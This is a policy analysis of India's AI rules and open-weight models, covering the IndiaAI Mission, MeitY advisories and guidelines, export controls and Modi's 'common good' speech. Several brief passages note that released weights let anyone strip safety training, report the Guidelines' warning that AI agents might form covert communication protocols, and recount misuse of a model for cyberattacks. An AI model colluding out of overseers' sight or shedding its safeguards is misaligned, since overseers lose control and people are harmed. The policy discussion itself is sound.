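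BharatGen could still matter more for release rules than Param2 suggests. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build* reported that BharatGen's whole range, up to the trillion-parameter model, would be open-source. Convergence Now reported a narrower plan to give developers smaller, distilled models, which BharatGen could do without publishing the weights of its largest models. But BharatGen has also agreed to lead India's initial participation in Project Tapestry, an international open consortium led by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Tapestry aims to build frontier AI in the open, which a ban on releasing weights would forbid.

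### Sarvam-105B

Sarvam unveiled its two language models at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and published their weights in March. Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* reports that the core group building them had about 15 people. Yotta Data Services supplied the GPUs through the Mission, and Nvidia gave technical help.

Because Sarvam trained its models from scratch, it could fix the vocabulary problem that had limited Sarvam-M, its earlier adaptation of a Mistral model. It designed a new tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, for all 22 of India's officially recognised languages and their 12 scripts. The company reports that this tokeniser uses fewer tokens per Indian-language word than several open-source ones. Sarvam trained the models on code, web pages, mathematics, specialist material and a large collection of text in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages.

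The larger model, Sarvam-105B, can take in 128,000 tokens at once, compared with 32,000 for the smaller one. Long inputs require more memory and computation because a language model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token and uses them each time it produces a new one. Sarvam-105B compresses these numbers using multi-head latent attention, which resembles DeepSeek's design. The smaller model saves memory more simply, by having several parts of the network share the same stored numbers. So even a model trained from scratch in India benefits from methods that foreign developers have made public.

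Sarvam also fine-tuned both models for safety. It used automated tools to find prompts that produced harmful answers, including some specific to India, and trained the models on better responses to them. Because the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can remove those safeguards with further training.

Sachdeva lists the scores that Sarvam reports for the larger model:

| Test | Sarvam-105B |
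|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.6 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 81.7 |
| Mathematics (Math500) | 98.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 71.7 |

On this evidence, the model performs about as well as others of its size, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Sarvam also claims that the model beats DeepSeek R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini on Tau 2 Bench, which tests whether a model can complete multi-step tasks. The company says the model trails some competitors on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

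None of these figures is an independent result. A developer chooses which tests to publish and which rivals to include, and can tune how it runs its own model. Sarvam's scores on MMLU and Math500 are so close to the maximum that those tests can hardly distinguish between strong models. The comparisons also make the model look a little better, since R1 had been public for more than a year when Sarvam released its weights. The claims are plausible for a competent model of this size, but they don't show that Sarvam had caught up with the leading companies.

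Its results in Indian languages matter more for the model's purpose. Sachdeva reports that Sarvam's models won about 90% of comparisons with rival models on Indian texts. That would be a large advantage, but such a result depends heavily on who judged the answers and which models they compared. Outsiders can check it by running the released weights on their own machines and repeating Sarvam's tests or writing new ones, without the company's permission.

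There is less evidence that people use the Mission's models than that the models are capable. Sachdeva found little public data on how many people use them through AIKosh, and little sign by early 2026 of large-scale adoption in government or industry. Even if few people use AIKosh, it is valuable because the Indian government controls it, whereas Hugging Face is a foreign host that might have to remove a model under an international ban. A ban on Indian weights would therefore need India's cooperation to be effective.

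### Slow progress and small scale

Critics of the Mission mostly complain that it spreads too little money over too many teams. In a report quoted in a Magzter article, analysts concluded that the fund "barely registers globally". Jibu Elias of the Mozilla Foundation told Mint that India lags well behind the United States and China, and that building data centres and language models does not automatically make a country sovereign. He wanted more patient investors and better conditions for researchers, many of whom leave India.

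Jaspreet Bindra, founder of the consultancy AI & Beyond, answered part of this criticism in Business Today. He argued that Indian teams had achieved a lot with limited capital and chips, and that the ability to build models at home mattered more than the models' size. But he also called Sarvam's 4,000 or so GPUs modest by world standards and thought Indians sometimes take "too much pride in frugality". His defence is persuasive about the teams' skill but less so about their competitiveness, because users choosing between finished models have no reason to make allowances for a small budget.

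The government replies that India does not need to match the largest models. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said in September 2025 that the country needed some large models and "a thousand smaller models to solve specific problems". EKA-1's focus on banking and the Dhir models' use in places with poor internet connections are consistent with that approach. BharatGen, which has received by far the most money, fits it less well because it plans a trillion-parameter model.

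Vaishnaw predicted that the first teams would present their models by the February summit. Sarvam and Gnani did, Sarvam ten months after its selection. Soket took about a year and a half. Sachdeva considers the programme on track because three of the 20 proposals had led to launches by February 2026. But the government chose some teams much later than others, so that share is a poor measure of how quickly any of them worked.

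Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the Mission is buying the wrong thing, because computing power gets cheaper every year without India's help while good data in Indian languages remains scarce. Soket's chief executive, Abhishek Upperwal, similarly told Inc42 that GPUs alone would not pay for collecting and cleaning data. Little of the Mission's budget goes to its datasets platform, which partly supports the argument, but teams can also spend their grants on data. Sarvam also needed chips in 2025 to train a model, so lower prices five years later would not have helped it.

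Private investors have not filled the funding gap for most teams. TelecomLive's *AI mission startups face funding gap* reports that Sarvam raised $234 million at a $1.5 billion valuation, while most of the other startups raised only a fraction of that. The Mission may therefore end up with one company able to train much larger models, plus BharatGen, which depends largely on grants.

According to CiOL, some observers doubt that a model can be sovereign if its weights are public, since foreign companies can then alter and use it freely. Public weights don't conflict with what Indian officials usually mean by "sovereign", because India keeps its own copy and the ability to build another. But the objection could become more attractive as Indian models improve and their developers have more to lose by releasing the weights. A government that wanted to accept limits on release could also use it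 as a nationalist justification.

### Mission 2.0

On 30 January 2026 Vaishnaw said that the first phase of the Mission would end within five or six months and that "AI Mission 2.0" would follow. The New Indian Express' *Govt preparing to launch AI Mission 2.0 after $70 bn investment* reports that he expected the second phase to have more money, but that he did not say how much. He also mentioned $70 billion of investment in computing infrastructure. That figure can't be the Mission's spending, because its five-year budget is about $1.2 billion.

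The only figure for an expanded programme comes from an older article, Outlook Business' *Explained*, written when the government had chosen just four startups. It reports a plan to nearly double the Mission's budget to about ₹20,000 crore. But two days after Vaishnaw's announcement, the government halved the Mission's annual allocation to ₹1,000 crore, as Mint's *AI mentioned 11 times, but budget cut* reports. The cut may reflect the Mission's failure to spend earlier allocations more than any loss of interest, but it makes a sudden doubling harder to believe.

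Vaishnaw's timetable implied that the Mission's second phase would launch by about the end of July 2026. In November, Financial Express was still describing the original Mission and its ₹10,372 crore budget, which suggests that the second phase had not begun. Vaishnaw had said the second phase would focus on democratising access to AI, but did not specify whether that meant publishing more weights or offering cheaper services.

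## India's domestic rules on releasing AI models

India has no law that specifically governs the release of AI models, so Sarvam did not need a regulator's approval to publish its weights. The government came closest to changing this in March 2024, when it told companies to get permission before offering untested models. It dropped the demand two weeks later.

### The permission requirement of March 2024

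Shortly before a national election, Google's Gemini chatbot angered the government with its answer to a journalist's question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. On 1 March 2024, MeitY then issued an advisory to platforms and "intermediaries", the Indian legal term for companies that store or transmit other people's material. The main provision, quoted in LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*, said companies could offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to users on the "Indian Internet" only "with explicit permission of the Government of India".

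The advisory also told companies to label such models as fallible, to warn users through a consent pop-up, and to embed metadata in AI-generated content so that officials could trace it. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) treats these terms as part of wider pre-election scrutiny of foreign technology companies. The advisory built on one about deepfakes from December 2023, as the law firm JSA explains in *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024).

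The advisory's legal force was doubtful. Advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. But MeitY tied this one to the "due diligence" that existing rules require of intermediaries, and an intermediary that neglects it can lose its legal immunity for what users post. Ignoring the advisory was therefore risky, even if a court might later rule that the ministry could not create a licensing system this way. Companies also could not tell whether they needed permission. Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* points out that the Information Technology Act (IT Act) defines neither "untested" nor "unreliable". Every language model makes mistakes, so a strict official could have applied the terms to all of them.

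Start-up founders objected at once, among them Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity (Dhameliya, *Advisory by MeitY on Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, 2024). On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a milder one. The table draws on Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries* and Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024).

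| | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Untested or unreliable models | Government permission and a label | A label |
| Warning to users | Consent pop-up | Pop-up or an equivalent |
| Report to the ministry | Required | Dropped |
| Unlawful content | Content that breaks the IT Rules | Content that breaks any applicable law |
| Compliance | Immediate | Immediate |

AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) says the reversal was presumably a response to industry concerns, which is the obvious explanation. In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024) counts the withdrawal as evidence of the government's agility. That is generous, because although the ministry corrected its mistake quickly, it apparently had not consulted the industry before issuing the advisory.

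The advisory didn't mention weights. Its wording could have covered both hosted chatbots and downloadable models, as long as a platform offered them to Indian users. But MeitY was worried about wrong or politically biased answers, while a ban on releasing weights addresses models that are dangerous because they work. The term "unreliable" doesn't describe a model that consistently helps someone write malware.

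Within weeks of a provocation, the ministry claimed the power to approve models, so it can't have had a deep objection to governments deciding which models people may use. It gave up the power when Indian founders complained. Founders would have less reason to complain about a ban that applied only to a few very large models, unless they were building on those models' weights.

### The 2025 Guidelines

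MeitY released its general AI policy, the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, on 5 November 2025 as a set of recommendations rather than a law. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, wrote the guidelines after the government had received more than 2,500 submissions on an earlier draft.

The committee adapted seven principles, or "sutras", from a Reserve Bank of India report on AI in finance:

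1. Trust is the foundation
2. People first
3. Innovation over restraint
4. Fairness and equity
5. Accountability
6. Understandable by design
7. Safety, resilience and sustainability

The third principle, that "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint", all other things being equal, is the one that advocates of a ban would have to address. The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights* objects that this puts speed of deployment ahead of precaution and people's rights. The principle does favour deployment by default. But other things are not equal when a model could help someone attack a power grid, so an official could support banning such a model without abandoning the principle. The official would have to show that the danger was real, and the committee elsewhere asks for "empirical evidence of harm", which is difficult to provide for a rule meant to act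 before the harm occurs.

A less well-known statement by MeitY's committee is a bigger obstacle to a ban on releasing model weights. The committee wrote that India's general approach is to govern the uses of AI through each sector's regulators and "not to regulate the underlying technology itself". A release ban regulates the technology itself, because it applies to the weights before anyone has used them.

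The committee also decided that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given its current assessment of the risks. It listed existing laws that apply to particular harms, such as the IT Act and the criminal code for impersonation by deepfake, and the data protection law for training on personal data without consent. These laws mostly penalise what someone does with a model or data, and the committee cited none that restricts publishing a model. S. Krishnan of MeitY said the government had consciously avoided prescriptive regulation, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

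The committee preferred voluntary commitments from companies, with public recognition and other incentives for those that adopt them. It advised regulators to avoid "mandatory approvals, licensing conditions" and similar burdens "unless deemed necessary". This advice nearly repudiates the March 2024 advisory, but it leaves room for exceptions. The committee expected some voluntary measures to become compulsory as the industry matured, and its long-term plan includes new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities".

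#### Open models

The Guidelines contain no provision on open-source or open-weight models. They list "open" among the qualities that AI systems should have, next to "fair" and "explainable". The committee wanted the government's safety institute to promote "open access tools", and described AIKosh as offering "permission-based access", with contributors keeping control over how others use their data.

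The omission is strange, because officials had by then been promising for months that IndiaAI Mission models would be openly available. It leaves developers free to publish, and it also means that India's main AI policy document contains no commitment to open weights that a ban would break.

The omission also matters for liability. MeitY's committee wanted a company's responsibility to depend on its function, the level of risk, and the care it had taken. It treated developers, deployers and users as separate actors, and customising and distributing a model as separate activities. But it did not explain how to divide the blame when a developer publishes a safe model and someone else removes the safeguards. If Parliament or the courts put most of the blame on the original developer, Indian companies might stop publishing their strongest models even without a ban. Developers would have little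 legal reason to withhold models if most of the blame fell on whoever removed the safeguards.

#### Loss of control

The committee named loss of control over AI systems as one of six main categories of risk, and warned that it "could disrupt public order and safety". In a passage on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, it warned that advanced systems might create covert protocols for communicating with one another, or collaborate in ways that make security problems worse. Under the "people first" principle, humans should have final control "as far as possible".

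The committee's remedies all apply to AI systems in use. It said people should be able to review and override a system's output at critical points. Where a system acts too fast for that, as in algorithmic trading, the operator should install circuit breakers or automatic limits. Critical sectors should also have regular monitoring and testing, audit trails and reporting procedures. In unusually firm language, the committee recommended that India "require" human oversight and other safeguards, especially around critical infrastructure.

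These are sensible duties for a bank or an electricity company, which a regulator can find and inspect. They are much less effective for published weights, because the people running the model may be anonymous or abroad and can omit the safeguards. The committee did not discuss this difference. An Indian negotiator could use its warnings to justify a limit on release, but the committee did not propose one.

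### Who would decide, and who would test

MeitY's committee proposed an AI Governance Group to develop India's position on AI governance and coordinate policy across ministries. The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair it. The committee's illustrative list of members includes the ministries of electronics, home affairs and external affairs, along with several regulators, but not the defence ministry. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee, including specialists in national security, would brief the group on new AI capabilities and on India's diplomacy. If other countries proposed a ban on releasing model weights, this group would be the natural place for ministries to agree on India's response.

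The IndiaAI Safety Institute already existed when the committee reported. The IndiaAI Mission set it up, and the committee wanted it to be the main body guiding the safe development and use of AI. Its tasks would include:

- testing and evaluating AI systems for risks
- drafting standards and methods of testing
- advising companies, regulators and the Governance Group
- studying emerging risks, and training officials
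- representing India in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

The committee gave the institute no power to demand a model before its release, delay the release, or punish a developer. A company could presumably volunteer a model for testing, but the Guidelines don't require it to. Enforcement stays with the sector regulators, none of which is responsible for general-purpose models as such. MeitY has overall charge of AI and would probably have to fill that gap.

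The Mission's safety research focuses on removing bias, protecting privacy, explaining models' decisions and machine unlearning. Unlearning is the most relevant to open weights, but current methods are easy to undo. The Mission's safety budget is also small for an institute that might have to evaluate the world's largest models. To apply a capability threshold, India would need either a much stronger institute or another country's test results, and relying on those results would weaken its control over the decision.

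### Firm rules on synthetic media

India regulates much more firmly when AI produces deceptive or abusive material. MeitY's committee called harmful deepfakes "a growing menace" requiring immediate action, and recommended new standards for identifying AI-generated content. In February 2026 the government amended the IT Rules, which are binding on intermediaries, to require services that generate realistic synthetic media to label it. Platforms must also now remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order, down from 36.

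MeitY kept the labelling part of its March 2024 advisory, and labelling became law within two years. The requirement for prior permission did not return. Part of the reason must be that deepfakes have already hurt identifiable people, especially women, and can disrupt elections, while few Indians can point to an injury caused by a model's release. Labelling also burdens companies less than waiting for approval.

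Open weights make these rules harder to enforce. A company that hosts a video generator can label every clip, but a person who runs the same model at home can turn the labelling off. The government has supported an open-weight video model, Varya, so it has either accepted this weakness or not yet thought much about it. If unlabelled deepfakes from open models became a political scandal, India might restrict those models for that reason alone. The restrictions would apply to image and video models, many of them small, rather than the most capable general models that supporters of an international ban worry about.

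India also has strict rules on cyber incidents. Directions issued in 2022 require organisations to report incidents to CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, within six hours and to keep their logs for 180 days. These duties apply after something has gone wrong. The committee's proposed database of AI incidents would be less strict, with confidential reporting and no threat of penalties.

The rest of the policy seems to have changed little in 2026. On 15 February, the government's press office still described "innovation over restraint" as the Guidelines' priority (PIB, 2026). Lokmat Times reported an undated reply to the upper house of Parliament in which a minister said that India combines legal and technical safeguards and is funding research on deepfake detection, privacy and cybersecurity. India does not appear to have restricted the release of weights in response to the year's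 serious cyber incidents involving frontier models.

### Could the IT Act carry a prohibition?

If India agreed to a ban, it would need a law to enforce it. The IT Act of 2000 is the obvious candidate, but it applies more easily to companies that host models than to companies that make them. It defines an intermediary as anyone who "receives, stores or transmits" an electronic record for another person, or provides a service connected with that record. Hugging Face fits that description when it stores a developer's weights, and AIKosh probably does too. The government could use rules under the Act to make such sites remove a prohibited model.

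A developer that publishes its own model on its own website isn't storing it for anyone else, so a ban that applied to hosts but not developers would be easy to avoid. MeitY's committee found the Act unclear about AI developers and deployers more broadly, and recommended that Parliament amend it.

The Act also allows the government to block public access to online material on grounds such as national security, as it did with hundreds of Chinese apps. Blocking would stop some people in India from downloading a foreign model, but an international ban would mainly require India to stop its own developers from publishing weights to the rest of the world.

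### Could export controls?

That makes export law look more promising. India controls trade in sensitive goods through a list called SCOMET (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies). The list covers nuclear, military and dual-use items, including software and technology, according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Handbook on India's Strategic Trade Control System* (2025). India aligns it with the control lists of the international export-control groups it belongs to.

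India's Ministry of External Affairs' *SCOMET List* (2025) already sets a threshold for AI hardware, controlling the export of any chip with a "total processing performance" of 6,000 or more. This score is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 750 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores exactly 6,000. (The list also gives 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers as an example that meets the threshold, but that comes to only 4,800 and looks like a mistake.) Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800.

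India has accepted a numerical limit on computing power in a binding list. This was easy to accept because India imports the affected chips and has no comparable industry whose exports would suffer. The same category of emerging technologies covers quantum computers and some chip-making equipment, but not AI models or their weights.

Adding one would not be enough, because the list does not control software that is "in the public domain". Information counts as public domain if anyone may pass it on without restriction, even if it is copyrighted. Weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, such as Sarvam's, would almost certainly qualify once they were online, but weights that come with conditions on who may have them might not. Officials might argue that weights are not software, since the list defines a program as a sequence of instructions and weights are only numbers. They could then class weights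 as "technology", but the list exempts public-domain technology as well.

If India simply added large models to the list, a company would need a licence to send its weights privately to one trusted laboratory abroad, but could argue that the public-domain exemption let it release them to everybody without one. The government could reply that weights are not in the public domain until someone publishes them, so the first upload is an export of a controlled item. The exemption does not settle that argument, and a government serious about a ban would not want to rely on winning it in court.

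One entry in the munitions section comes close to covering dangerous AI. It controls software "specially designed or modified" for offensive military cyber operations. This might include a model that a developer had fine-tuned for such attacks, but not a general model that is good at hacking, since nobody designed it for that purpose. The public-domain exemption could again exclude the fine-tuned model if the developer had published its weights.

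To ban the release of model weights through SCOMET, India would therefore have to add an entry for weights above a threshold and deny them the public-domain exemption. Information-security software, which includes encryption software, is a partial precedent. India's Ministry of External Affairs denies it the exemption for ordinary retail software but leaves the public-domain exemption in place, so a ban on releasing weights would have to go further than India's encryption controls.

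India might not need an Act of Parliament to add published model weights to the SCOMET list, since the list's footnotes record earlier additions that the government made by official notification. India also follows the international groups' control lists closely. If one of those groups agreed to control published weights, Indian officials could copy the entry into SCOMET as they have copied others. Acting alone would be a harder decision, because it would put Indian developers under a restriction that their foreign competitors did not face.

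## Modi's argument that AI should be shared as a common good

India's rules leave developers free to publish a model's weights, but they don't commit the government to defending that freedom. Prime Minister Narendra Modi made the fullest official case for openness in a speech at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. The speech isn't binding, and parts of it advertised Indian technology companies, but in it Modi explained why India says it wants countries to share AI. His argument is more convincing about fairness than about safety.

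### What Modi said

Modi began with inclusion, saying that AI must not reduce people to "mere data points or raw material" and that the world must therefore democratise it, especially in the Global South. Later he complained that some countries and companies regard AI as a "strategic asset" and want to develop it confidentially. He said India "thinks differently" and believes AI will benefit the world only when people share it. Once "codes are open and shared", he said, "millions of young minds can make them safer and better". He therefore asked his audience to develop AI as a "Global Common Good", according to the official English text from PMINDIA.

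Modi claimed both that sharing AI spreads its benefits and that sharing makes it safer. A government could believe one without the other. Only the safety claim directly counters the argument for a release ban, since a supporter of a ban can agree that open models spread benefits.

He spoke mostly in Hindi, and the transcript on his website, *PM Modi outlines the M.A.N.A.V. vision for AI* (narendramodi.in, 2026), has a stronger version of the safety claim. In it, he said that "our" millions of young minds will be able to improve AI only when code is open (the Hindi word is *tabhi*, "only then"). This makes openness a condition for outsiders' help, but it doesn't rule out a company making a closed model safe by itself.

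Modi said "code" in both languages and did not mention weights or any threshold of size or danger. Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, called the speech "a strong pitch for open-source AI development", and most listeners would have understood it that way. But a developer could publish all its training software, keep the weights private, and still do what Modi literally asked. India could therefore sign a ban on releasing weights without contradicting his words, although it would have to explain the apparent inconsistency.

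Modi had made much the same argument abroad before the speech. In Paris in February 2025 he called for "open-source systems that enhance trust and transparency", according to PMINDIA's text. That November he told the G20 summit in Johannesburg that technology was becoming concentrated in a few hands and should follow "open-source" models rather than "exclusive" ones, according to the Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G20 Summit* (2025). The timing of the speech still made it look like a reply to Washington. A day earlier Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had said that the United States wanted the whole world, including India, to build on America's AI "stack". Pawan Khera of the opposition Congress party accused Krishnan of treating India as a "puppet state" and the government of compromising India's autonomy.

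The G20 speech is also the best evidence that Modi sees no conflict between open source and international rules. He proposed a global compact on AI in the same session. The Free Press Journal's *At G20, PM Modi Calls For Human-Centric AI* lists its principles as transparency, human oversight, safety by design and the prevention of misuse. Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20* adds that he wanted restrictions on deepfakes and on the use of AI for crime and terrorism. These restrictions apply to what people do with AI, which is also the approach of MeitY's 2025 Guidelines. He also asked for global standards in New Delhi, but the ones he described were watermarks and labels for AI-generated content.

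One passage in Modi's February speech suggests that India would be hard to persuade to accept a ban. He divided the world into people who see fear in AI (*bhay*) and people who see fortune (*bhagya*), and he put India firmly in the second group. Yet he had earlier compared AI to nuclear power, which has both destroyed and contributed. That comparison fits badly with his argument that code should be open so that young people can improve it, because no government publishes its nuclear weapon designs for that purpose.

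### MANAV and the "open sky"

Modi also presented a framework called MANAV, after the Hindi word for "human", in which each letter stands for a principle. PIB's *PM Narendra Modi's Human-Centric AI Odyssey* (2026), an official explainer dated the day of the speech, matches each principle with existing government work.

| Principle | Modi's explanation | Examples in the official explainer |
|---|---|---|
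| **M**oral and ethical systems | AI should follow ethical guidelines | AI lessons in schools; 250,946 public pledges to use AI responsibly |
| **A**ccountable governance | Transparent rules and robust oversight | The IndiaAI Mission; the 2025 Guidelines |
| **N**ational sovereignty | Data belongs to those who generate it | Indian chips, datasets, computing capacity and models |
| **A**ccessible and inclusive | AI should be a multiplier, not a monopoly | Shared GPUs; AIKosh; digital public infrastructure |
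| **V**alid and legitimate | AI must be lawful and verifiable | The 2026 rules on synthetic media; auditing tools |

None of the principles mentions open source. "Accessible and inclusive" comes closest, but the government's examples are mainly cheaper computing and shared data, both of which could continue under a ban on releasing weights. An official who wanted to accept such a ban could quote "robust oversight" to justify it.

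Sovereignty is harder to reconcile with Modi's appeal to share. Modi spoke of sovereignty over data, while PIB extends it to algorithms and digital infrastructure. A country that wants control over its algorithms has reason to want copies of other countries' weights, but also to keep its own best weights at home. Eleven days before Modi criticised those who treat AI as a strategic asset, a government PIB backgrounder called AI a "strategic national tool" for democratising technology. Modi was objecting to secrecy, so the two statements do not flatly contradict each other, but their similar wording shows how easily India could come to regard its own models in the way he criticised.

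Modi's most quoted line was that the world must give AI "the open sky" but keep "the command in our own hands". He was talking about people keeping the final say over a machine's advice, and his example was a GPS device that suggests a route while the driver decides whether to take it. The official summary, PMINDIA (2026), has him saying that command must remain in "human hands". People can keep that final say whether or not anyone has published the model's weights. The Week's *PM Modi unveils 'MANAV' vision, a human-first, shared AI future* (2026) turned the line into "firm reins" in its headline. Without the GPS example, either version sounds like a government promising to restrain AI developers.

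### Where the argument comes from

Modi's language of inclusion goes back at least to 2018, when NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, proposed "#AIforAll" as India's brand in its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. NITI Aayog wanted AI to serve "social and inclusive growth" and chose five sectors to start with: health care, agriculture, education, cities and transport. It also wanted India to be a "garage" where solutions could be developed for other developing countries to use. Modi expressed the same idea in 2026 when he claimed that any AI model that succeeds in India can work anywhere.

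NITI Aayog acknowledged that India was some distance from producing pioneering AI, and recommended using its "late-movers' advantage" to adapt technology from elsewhere while it built up its research. A country with that plan gains a lot when others publish their work. Sarvam-M and Varya, built on French and Chinese weights, are examples of this approach. India's self-interest doesn't make Modi's argument wrong, but it suggests that India's support for sharing would be tested if Indian companies ever had models that others wanted to copy.

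India's preference for open-source software predates Modi's argument about AI. A 2012 national policy listed it among its objectives, and in 2015 the Department of Electronics & Information Technology's *Policy on Adoption of Open Source Software for Government of India* made open source the "preferred option" for government systems. Departments must ask suppliers to consider open source, and suppliers must explain if they leave it out. A department can still buy closed software if no open product does the job, its staff lack the skills, or it has an urgent or strategic need.

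The policy's stated aims were long-term strategic control and lower costs. Security was only one of the factors departments had to weigh when comparing products. Modi's claim that openness makes technology safer was therefore not India's main reason for adopting open source, and India might keep its preference even if that claim proved false.

Another policy from 2015 told departments to share the source code of their applications with one another. *State of Openness in India's E-Governance Applications* (Hembram, 2025), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, reports that the policy exempted software that was strategically important or had consequences for national security. So the government has combined a general preference for openness with a security exception before. The precedent is limited, because that exception let the Indian state decide whether to withhold its own software,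 whereas a ban on releasing model weights would restrict private developers, perhaps on a foreign body's judgement.

Hembram also found that practice lagged behind policy. Departments were still locked into contracts with proprietary vendors, and critics accused some government projects of "open washing", or claiming to be open when they weren't. India has evidently been able to tolerate a good deal of closed software while praising open software.

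### Digital public infrastructure and Bhashini

To describe what shared AI might look like, Indian officials usually point to the country's digital public infrastructure, a set of common systems, such as digital identity and payments, on which the government and private companies build services. The best known is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets people send money instantly between accounts at different banks. Shortly before the summit, Sunayna Dabas, a diplomat at the Indian embassy in Washington, said the world was looking to India for a similarly cheap and scalable "stack" for AI, according to Stimson Center's *Democratizing AI* (2026), the transcript of a think-tank event.

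UPI is open in that many companies can connect to it, but a payment app doesn't get its own copy of the network to alter. Hembram explains that India made this kind of openness policy in 2015, when it told government agencies to publish interfaces that let other software use their systems. The AI equivalent would be a dependable, low-priced hosted model, which a ban on releasing weights would allow. But India controls UPI. To offer a comparable AI service without relying on a foreign company's goodwill, it would need its own weights or a licence to run someone else's.

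Dabas defined democratising AI as making its infrastructure available and affordable to everyone. She listed three ways to do this (better datasets, cheaper computing, and connecting AI to digital public infrastructure) but didn't include publishing weights.

Bhashini, the government's language platform, shows what inclusion means in practice. As Dabas pointed out, a farmer in a remote district may find it much easier to leave a voice message than to type. Suppose such a farmer speaks Odia and wants to know when to sow, but the advice exists only in English. A voice service would typically use one model to transcribe the question and another to translate it, then translate the answer back into Odia and read it aloud. If the first model transcribes the local name of a crop incorrectly, the service will give a fluent answer to the wrong question.

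The farmer needs only a working phone service. The start-up that provides it could also manage without model weights if it could afford the fees and the models were good enough. The weights matter most to the engineers who have to fix the service, who can use them to train the speech model on recordings from the farmer's district instead of waiting for a foreign supplier to do it.

People have to make those recordings. At the Stimson event, Anand Raghuraman, who works on public policy at Mastercard, described a cooperative called Karya that gives people with low incomes, mainly women, small digital tasks that produce training data in neglected Indian languages. This is a different kind of inclusion, closer to Modi's remark about not treating people as raw material.

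Mittal describes Bhashini as a repository of multilingual datasets that combines open and proprietary models for translation, so the ministry that runs it has accepted closed models in India's main project for linguistic inclusion. A ban on releasing the most capable general models wouldn't directly affect specialised speech or translation models, which can be far smaller. It could affect them indirectly, since developers use large open models to improve small ones. Sarvam, for instance, took many of its Indian-language training answers from DeepSeek R1.

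### Does openness make AI safer?

Modi's safety claim comes from software, where it has a good deal of truth. Anyone can read an open program's source code, and many projects publish a list of known faults. Hembram describes a wide community of users and developers who review the code and contribute improvements. In the simplest case, a programmer finds and corrects the faulty line, others check the correction, and users install the new version.

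Model weights can't be read the way source code can. Sarvam's engineers noticed from the answers of Mistral's model that it couldn't do basic arithmetic in Hindi, and they corrected the fault with more training. There was no faulty line for them to find among the model's 24 billion numbers. Researchers who have the weights can study what happens inside a model, but they are still a long way from being able to check it as they would check a program.

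Repairs are also less predictable than in a program, where a programmer can often change one function without affecting the rest. Training changes many weights together and can damage abilities that nobody meant to change. Sarvam lost a significant part of the same model's knowledge when it tried to add Indian-language tokens. Millions of young minds can each suggest a correction to a program for almost nothing, but testing a correction to a large model takes chips that most of them don't have.

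The most serious difference between software and models appears after someone finds a fix. Old copies of software survive too, but the people running them are usually at risk from any security hole in them, so they have a reason to update. Someone who wants to use a model for a cyberattack has no reason to replace a copy that helps with one that refuses, and the developer can't recall the old copy.

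Modi's claim therefore holds for faults that users want to fix, such as poor Hindi or political bias. Indian engineers have improved foreign models in these ways because the weights were public. The claim fails for abilities that some users want to keep, which are the ones a release ban would target. His claim that sharing makes AI better is well supported, but whether it makes AI safer depends on who is in danger.

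### Who checks a closed model

Modi could fairly reply that secrecy has its own dangers. If only the developer can examine a model properly, everyone else has to take the developer's safety claims on trust. Vivan Amin of Microsoft Research told the Stimson audience that customers of a closed model are "renting intelligence". They can't see how the company built it or what an update has changed, or be sure how long it will remain available. He called the ability to inspect a model "non-negotiable" if AI is to become public infrastructure.

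Users can test a closed model for bias by asking it thousands of questions and comparing the answers, so Amin overstated the case when he said they can't inspect one. But the company can change the model the next day, which makes the results hard to reproduce, and it can close a researcher's account. Outsiders also can't test how easily further training would remove the safeguards unless the company lets them train the model. With published weights, they can run all these tests, repeat them years later, and report results the developer dislikes.

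Access to weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will do this work. Jibu Elias, an independent researcher who helped create IndiaAI and once led its research, warned at the same event that responsibility moves "downstream" to the firms that adapt an open model. They have to evaluate and document what they have made, and many Indian firms are still learning how. He suggested shared safety tests for open-weight models. According to Mittal, speakers at the summit also wanted open evaluation tools, but some noted that researchers can use such tools and still keep their findings secret.

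Keeping a model closed doesn't prevent misuse either. Raghuraman mentioned a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group used one of the company's models to carry out cyberattacks on businesses and governments. The case supports both sides. Attackers used the model even though Anthropic had kept its weights private, but Anthropic could notice the misuse because it was running the model. If the attackers had run their own copy, no one else could have noticed it that way.

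The argument from scrutiny strongly supports giving weights to independent researchers, a far smaller group than everyone with an internet connection. A ban could let vetted teams study withheld models on secure machines, but someone would have to choose the teams. If American companies or the American government chose them, Indian researchers could reasonably expect to be among the last to get access. Guaranteeing places for Indian institutions would address much of Modi's concern about safety, but his concern about fairness would remain because researchers who may only examine a model still can't build anything with it.

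## The New Delhi Declaration and the agreements attached to it

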